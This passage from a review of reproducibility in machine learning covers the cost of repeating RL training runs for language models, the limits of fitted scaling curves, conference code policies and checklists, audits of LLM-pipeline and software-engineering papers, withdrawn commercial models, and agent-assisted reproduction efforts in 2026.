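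The names of the options can also mislead. Liu and colleagues describe DAPO as averaging over tokens, and their formula divides by the number of tokens in all answers to one problem. Khatri and colleagues call that formula a prompt average and use "token average" for an average over the entire batch. If the answers to one problem total 1,000 tokens and those to another total 9,000, a prompt average gives each problem half of the weight, while an average over the batch gives the second problem 90 percent. A reader who implements "token-level loss" from the name alone could choose either.

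The advice on averaging can also change with the kind of reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) notes that experts usually recommend averaging over tokens for long answers. But when training with a learned reward model began to collapse early, switching to averaging within each answer kept the answers from growing and stabilized the run. Together with other adjustments, this extended stable training from 350 steps to 950.

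### The price of five repeats

Khatri's team used 80 GPUs for a typical run, so 16,000 GPU-hours took 200 hours, or a little over eight days. Repeating that run five times would take 80,000 GPU-hours, which is 42 days on the same machines and a fifth of the budget of the whole study. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, each run costs $48,000 and the five repeats cost $240,000. (One appendix gives the length of these runs as 1,600 GPU-hours, but this must be a misprint, since the rest of the paper gives 16,000.)

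Those repeats would measure only one recipe, and comparing two with five runs each would take 160,000 GPU-hours. If the standard deviation of the ceiling is 0.015, the standard error of the difference is 0.015 × √(2/5), or 0.0095, so a gap would have to be about 0.022 to be significant. The ceilings in the second round were closer together than that, so even this experiment probably couldn't rank them. Five runs each of ScaleRL and the seven variants listed in an appendix would take 640,000 GPU-hours, more than the original study used.

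Most university groups can't pay for an experiment of this size. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter post about the paper, says academics have found such work hard to copy because they lack both stable training software and the compute for experiments. According to the post, the software was likely to improve sooner.

In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argued that reliable comparisons often require too much computation, even for much smaller agents. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks, for a total of about 37 million runs. They then drew small samples from these results to imitate ordinary experiments, much as Agarwal's team had done for Atari.

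Even with 100 runs per pair, the confidence interval for an algorithm's overall performance was about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. With fewer runs, the bootstrap intervals often missed the true value. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per task, which is feasible when a run takes minutes and a laboratory has thousands of processor cores, but not when each run takes hours on a GPU.

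These numbers depend on a demanding goal. Jordan and colleagues wanted to find the best of eight algorithms, widened their intervals to allow for 112 algorithm-task pairs, and counted two algorithms as different only if their intervals did not overlap. When two averages have equal standard errors, the no-overlap rule requires a gap 1.4 times as large as a direct test of the difference would, and therefore about twice as many runs to detect the same gap. A researcher who compares one new method with one baseline needs far fewer runs. For example, nineteen runs of each algorithm should be enough to detect the gap between SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah.

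Their argument is therefore strongest against tables that rank many similar methods. With language models, runs with correct rewards seem to vary less, but each run takes thousands of times more compute.

### Cheaper ways to check

One response is to make each run faster. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) notes that reliable comparisons can require thousands of hours, and offers simulated tasks that run on fast hardware. This works when the simulator is the slow part. In Khatri's runs, 64 of the 80 GPUs were generating answers, so the slow part was the language model.

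Jordan and colleagues propose using small controlled experiments to test how an algorithm works, because a benchmark can show that it scored well but not why. In one example, they compared ways of making an agent explore a grid of four rooms with two goals. Starting episodes from rarely visited places improved the agent's behavior across the whole grid, not just along its usual route. In their survey of 144 experimental papers from a 2022 conference, 91 percent had benchmark comparisons and 35 percent had a test of this kind.

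They also consider the case where a researcher has enough compute for only one run. The researcher can save the agent partway through, then train briefly from that copy with each of two settings. Zhong's team did something similar for rounding errors when they counted how many token probabilities moved in the wrong direction during the first ten steps. Such a test can establish a mechanism with little compute, but it can't show that the mechanism determines the final score. A method that does better over a short stretch may level off at a lower score.

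Curve fitting is meant to fill that gap by predicting the end of a run from its beginning. The best evidence for it outside language models is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), which trained game-playing agents with small amounts of compute and predicted the best batch size and learning rate for runs ten times larger. In the game Starpilot, the predicted settings scored 32.0 and the best settings found by search scored 32.3. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8.

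The method needs many small runs, which reduces the saving. Zeyu Zheng's team tried seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four model sizes at each of seven budgets, for a total of 1,372 configurations. They trained with several seeds to reduce the noise. To predict performance, they had to replace average return, which did not extrapolate well, with an Elo rating based on how often one agent outscores another on the same levels. The Elo rating extrapolated well to runs up to 100 times larger. The team doubts that such scaling laws exist for every environment.

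For language models, the ceiling is the hardest value to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) did not try, because most of its runs ended before the curve began to flatten. When C is far below C<sub>mid</sub>, the formula is approximately

$$R_C \approx R_0 + (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

Early in training, a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks almost the same as a low ceiling with an early one. Suppose B is 1 and two methods start at 30 percent. One has a ceiling of 50 percent and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 70 percent and a midpoint of 4,000. After 200 GPU-hours, the first has gained 1.8 points and the second 1.9. No realistic test could distinguish these gains, although the ceilings are 20 points apart.

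The formula also can't describe a collapse, since its curve never falls. Khatri's version of the original GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, and a fit to the first 4,000 would have predicted steady improvement. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used the highest score as the ceiling for runs that the curve didn't fit. This introduces the same bias toward lucky measurements that inflated CURL's published Atari scores.

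Even an accurate forecast may not apply to other tests. Khatri and colleagues fitted success rates on problems from the same collection as the training data. With small batches, these rates kept improving after scores on other tests had stopped rising. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the mix of training data and the kind of task. According to Interconnects, the ScaleRL experiments also don't show how other training data would change the curves, or how to choose a base model.

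Fitted curves still help researchers decide which recipes are worth a long run. They don't replace repeated runs, because chance variation in a single run also affects the curve fitted to it.

### Thirty-seven methods in seven frameworks

With so few independent checks, users may treat a method's inclusion in a training framework as a recommendation. Only 37 of the 1,598 methods in Pan's October 2026 study had been added to any of the seven frameworks. The quarterly groups of papers grew from 72 papers to 386, but the number of methods added within 180 days of publication stayed between five and seven per group.

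Inclusion in a framework is weak evidence that a method works. Recent methods entered a framework a median of about 30 days after their first public version, which is less time than five successive 16,000 GPU-hour runs would take on 80 GPUs. Reviewers mostly raised concerns about design, missing tests and documentation. Pan examined 88 accepted code contributions, of which only 26 came with training results and 41 had an unresolved concern when the maintainers accepted them. Twelve of the 37 methods entered frameworks only through code from their own authors. The study has no data on how many people use an included method or what results they get.

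Exclusion from the frameworks is even weaker evidence of a method's merit than inclusion. Of the 1,561 methods that no framework included, 1,500 had no record in the frameworks' public discussions, so most were apparently never proposed. Maintainers had declined or redirected proposals for only 12. Of 28 unaccepted code contributions, 17 were still open and had waited a median of 196 days without an answer. Some methods don't need to be included, because users can add them in their own code.

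The included methods differed from the others partly in compute. Among papers from 2025, 41 percent of those included involved training a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10 percent of a sample of the others. Releasing code made no visible difference, since 44 percent of both groups had done so. Large experiments may provide better evidence, but they may also just attract more attention, and Pan's data can't separate the two effects.

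The methods a training framework includes can be only loosely connected to the evidence for them. In June 2025, a developer added an optional correction to the NeMo-RL framework's formula for the penalty on drifting from the starting model, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the correction standard whenever the penalty was on. By contrast, the TRL library added CISPO in a change named after Khatri and colleagues' study, later than other frameworks did.

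## Audits of what papers report, and whether checklists helped

Few groups can afford to repeat a large training run, so conferences have mostly tried to improve what authors disclose. Henderson's team had also put disclosure first among their recommendations. Joelle Pineau, a co-author of their 2017 paper, later worked on the best-known attempt, at the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference.

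### The NeurIPS program of 2019

Pineau and colleagues describe a program with a code policy, a checklist and a reproduction challenge.

Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected researchers to release code by the final deadline if their accepted paper presented a new algorithm, but it didn't enforce this. They could submit a reimplementation instead of the program that had produced their results. A reimplementation is cleaner, but it can leave out the kind of unlisted detail that gave PPO most of its lead over TRPO.

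All authors had to complete the checklist at submission, and again for the final version if their paper was accepted. They had to state whether the paper included the hyperparameters used and the range considered, the exact number of evaluation runs, clearly defined error bars, and a link to the code. The checklist didn't mention random seeds, and no question covered how many times the authors had trained each model. An author who trained one model and tested it 64 times could truthfully answer "yes" to every question about statistics.

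Volunteers in the challenge, many of them students on machine learning courses, tried to reproduce accepted papers. They signed up for 173 of them, about 12 percent, and 84 reports went through review. Pineau's team didn't calculate a success rate, because most reports were too nuanced for a single score. Such a rate wouldn't have represented the conference anyway, since the volunteers chose the papers.

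Code sharing did increase:

| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | With code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Optional | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for new algorithms | 40% | 74.4% |

The share at NeurIPS rose by at least 24 percentage points in a year, but the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reached nearly the same level under a different policy, so some of the rise would probably have happened without the program.

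The checklist answers were not always reliable. Reviewers confirmed that code was provided for 71.5 percent of the submissions whose authors said they had included it. 36 percent of authors answered that error bars did not apply, although only 9 percent of submissions were mainly theoretical. Roughly a quarter of all submissions therefore had experiments for which the authors saw no need for error bars.

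Papers with code received higher review scores, but this may be because careful authors are more likely to share code. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that the program improved the papers. Testing this would have required rerunning the experiments in random samples of papers from before and after the program.

### Eleven years of documentation

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each experimental paper, the model checked for a link to code, public datasets, the division of the data into training and test sets, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and the experimental setup. The share with a link to code rose from 13 to 69 percent.

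The team compared how fast reporting of each of the seven items improved at each conference before and after the conference introduced a checklist. Improvement was faster afterward in only 15 of 35 cases, so they found no evidence that checklists sped it up. The exception was hardware, which authors can describe in a sentence. Its reporting improved faster afterward at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the rate rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year.

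This test could miss a real effect. It would not detect a sudden jump in the year a checklist was introduced if improvement then returned to its old rate. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and one of the five conferences had introduced only an optional statement. Improvement sped up in five of seven cases at NeurIPS and in ten of 28 at the other conferences. Five or more out of seven would happen by chance 23 percent of the time, so a modest effect at NeurIPS is possible but far from established.

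Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent. They calculated these figures from the results of an earlier study by Gundersen, one of the co-authors, without rerunning any papers. That study reproduced 86 percent of papers that shared code and data and 33 percent of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64 percent of papers shared both and 27 percent shared only data, which gives 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or 64 percent.

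The 86 percent comes from six successes in seven attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 97 percent. If the true rate were 49 percent, the estimate for 2024 would fall to 40 percent. Coakley's team call the estimate highly uncertain. The estimate also counts any link to code as complete, working code.

None of the seven items covers seeds or the number of runs. A paper could satisfy all of them with a single training run, so better documentation since 2014 doesn't mean that authors now measure training-seed variance. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) makes the related criticism that most research on checklists measures the quality of reporting and not whether anyone could reproduce the results.

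### How authors fill in a checklist

In 2025, the large language processing conference EMNLP published the checklists of all its accepted papers. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analyzed 3,214 of these checklists, each with 23 questions. One question is whether the paper specifies if a result is a single run, an average or a maximum. Many of the scores discussed earlier were reported without this information.

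Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. In the main track, 44.9 percent of these explanations were poor, and some were empty. About 6 percent of all checklists contained contradictory answers, such as "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it.

Authors also have an incentive to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted at higher rates and some authors gave the same answer to every question. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a self-reported checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who invented their results could fill it in just as easily.

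### Fifty-five papers on language-model pipelines

Newer systems need more documentation than these checklists ask for. A language-model pipeline combines several steps, such as searching a document collection, calling other programs and having a second model judge the answer. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, audited 55 papers on such systems from 2022 to 2025. They looked for eight things a reader would need to rerun the evaluation:

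- the prompts that produce the answers
- the prompts or criteria given to the judge
- the judge model and its settings
- the version of the document collection
- the specifications of any tools
- the intermediate steps, such as search results and tool calls
- the scoring procedure
- randomness controls, such as a seed, the number of runs or the sampling method

Randomness controls were missing from 75 percent of the papers, intermediate steps from 61 percent, the judge's prompts from 37 percent, and its settings from 27 percent. These figures may be somewhat high, because the auditors counted unclear cases as missing.

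Pattnayak and Bhatia then tried to reconstruct the evaluations in 20 of the papers from the text and appendix, without opening any linked code or running the evaluations. They reported success for two. Success required complete descriptions of the model, the prompts and the sampling settings, among other things, but their table lists none of the 20 papers as describing any of these three in full, so by their stated rule the count should be zero. A reader who used the linked code would probably do better.

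The 75 percent figure is also less serious than it sounds, because if a paper gives its prompts but no seed, a reader can run the evaluation ten times and see how much the score varies. A missing prompt is worse because the reader has to invent one, and the wording can affect the result. In the experiments on random rewards, changing only the prompt's wording moved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19 points. Pattnayak and Bhatia judged missing prompts to be the main obstacle in 40 percent of the papers and uncontrolled randomness in 10 percent.

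### Five runnable studies out of 69

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined papers with language-model experiments from two 2024 software engineering conferences, ICSE and ASE, and also ran the code.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Language-model experiments | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Also shared code and data that looked complete | 18 |
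| Could run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Most of the obstacles were ordinary. Of the 85 papers, 35 shared no code or data and another 15 shared too little to be usable. Among the 18 more promising papers, six had missing files and six had problems with software library versions. Angermeir's team chose not to ask the original authors for help, although such help was associated with a much higher success rate in Raff's reimplementations.

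They ran each of the five remaining studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They considered a published value reproducible if it fell within the middle 95 percent of their own results. The table shows some examples. (The Pan in the first row is not the Pan who studied training frameworks.)

| Study and task | Published | Middle 95% of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Pan et al., translating programs from Python | 79.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 |
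| Ahmed et al., summarizing Python code | 16.4 | 14.5 to 15.5 |
| Zhou et al., precision in finding security flaws | 75.2 | 53.1 to 81.5 |
| Xiao et al., one score on Mac system logs | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 |

This rule makes unstable results more likely to pass. Zhou's value passes because the reruns span 28 points, while Xiao's fails by 0.015 because the reruns were almost identical. The size of the gap is more informative than whether a value passes, and by that measure Xiao's results reproduced best of the four.

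Pan's result has by far the largest gap, but the cause is unclear. The original paper named GPT-4 without a version, so Angermeir's team had to choose one. They also had to build the software environment that ran the translated programs. The gap could come from the model, the environment or the original experiment.

Ahmed's case matters more for the scientific conclusion. The published method had improved on a simpler way of prompting the model. In the reruns, it was still slightly better for Java but worse for Python and PHP, so which method is better now depends on the programming language.

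ACM's badges for shared code and data were a poor guide to which code would work. About a year after the conferences, Angermeir and colleagues found that eight of the papers with ACM's "reusable" badge had incomplete, broken or poorly documented materials. They report this as half of 16 papers, although their breakdown by conference adds up to 15.

### Models that change or disappear

Five of the 18 promising papers used a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Classical deep reinforcement learning rarely had this problem. Henderson's team, for example, trained their own small networks, and anyone with the simulator and the code could train new ones. A commercial language model runs on its owner's computers, so researchers can send it prompts but never have the weights.

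The owner can also update a model while keeping its name. "gpt-4o" has several dated versions, and a program that specifies only "gpt-4o" may get a different one next year. OpenAI promises that a dated version will stay stable. Angermeir's team couldn't test that promise, because too few of the studies had specified a dated version.

They also found no sign that naming an exact version helped, but five studies are very weak evidence. Their summary table lists Ahmed's study as having fixed the version, but they write in the text that neither the paper nor its code named one. If the text is right, Xiao's is the only one of the five studies whose code fixed a version.

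Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can rerun the experiments that used it. Most of Ahmed's study used the withdrawn model code-davinci-002, so that part can only be replicated with a different model. The same problem can affect reinforcement learning papers even when the trained model is public. Huang's team used GPT-3.5 to judge summaries, so their results depend partly on a model that another company controls.

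Researchers can limit the damage by publishing every answer and every judgment. Readers can then recompute the score and try a different judge, although they can't generate new answers. Researchers can also repeat the main comparison on a model with downloadable weights, which no one can withdraw from people who already have a copy. About half of the 85 papers included no such model.

### What developers disclose about training

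Downloadable weights give researchers access to a model but don't reveal how the developer trained it. Pan, who wrote the framework study, also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Seven of the reports describe training on in-house systems, which outsiders generally can't inspect. Only four name one of the seven public frameworks in the study. The report on OpenAI's gpt-oss gives no detail about its reinforcement learning methods.

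Pan also checked the reports for 13 methods that at least three frameworks include. Only two reports mentioned trying one of these methods and dropping it. MiniMax-M1's developers rejected a higher upper clipping limit, and Ring-1T's rejected truncated importance sampling. The other developers presumably also tried methods that failed. Without knowing how many recipes a developer tried, a reader can't judge how much of the final score comes from picking the best of many noisy results.

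Researchers have given several reasons for withholding code and data. Those who objected to the NeurIPS policy cited private data, proprietary software and experiments too large for anyone else to repeat. Pineau and colleagues replied to the last objection that other groups had reproduced AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months. Coakley's team add the wish to keep a competitive advantage. These reasons could justify keeping a training dataset secret, but they are less convincing for withholding the number of runs behind a score, which would be of little use to a competitor.

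A few developers release almost everything. The OLMo models come with their training data, code and intermediate versions. Suppose an outsider wants to check a claim that reinforcement learning improved a model's mathematics:

| What the outsider wants to know | Commercial interface | Weights only, such as gpt-oss | Weights, data and code, such as OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model get the published score? | Yes, until the owner changes or withdraws it | Yes | Yes |
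| Were the test questions in the training data? | Indirect evidence only | Indirect evidence only | Yes, by searching the data |
| How much did reinforcement learning add? | No | Only with the model from before that stage | Yes |
| Would a new training seed give a similar gain? | No | No | Yes, with enough compute |
| How many other recipes failed? | No | No | Only if the developer reports them |

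The item in the second row was central to the dispute over random rewards, where Wu's team had only indirect evidence about Qwen's training data. With OLMo, they could have searched the training text. Mao could not have compared two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model if its developers had released only the final weights.

### Conference rules in 2026

The main change in 2026 is that NeurIPS has made the challenge, which began as a course project, an official track on a trial basis. The challenge had run every year until 2025, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Successful reproductions are as welcome as failures, which should reduce the incentive to look only for errors. The first papers are due to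 appear in Sydney at the conference that opens on December 6, 2026.

Requirements for ordinary papers have changed much less. NeurIPS still uses a submission checklist. ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers it in its decisions, and the wording of this policy is almost the same as in 2019. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, requires a checklist but leaves code optional. Even the new NeurIPS track does not require authors to share their code, though it "strongly" recommends it.

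Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, have made it much easier to check papers on a large scale. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to use these agents to test the major claims of every paper at that conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, compared with the 173 that volunteers took on in 2019. They fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12 percent, and verified at least one claim in 51 percent.

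The other 49 percent did not necessarily fail, since missing materials and small-scale tests limited what the agents could check. In 19 days, most participants also could not have tested claims that depend on a 16,000 GPU-hour training run. An automated judge assessed the results. It found at least one false or disputed claim in 23 percent of the papers, but some of these may be the agents' mistakes. Different teams reached conflicting conclusions on 242 papers.

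Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, tried a slower approach that involves each paper's authors. The authors first state what their code should reproduce and what it can't. An agent checks the code against that statement, the authors respond or make corrections, and the agent checks again. Across 36 papers with 133 tables and figures of results, the process raised 20 issues that human reviewers considered valid, early enough for the authors to fix them.
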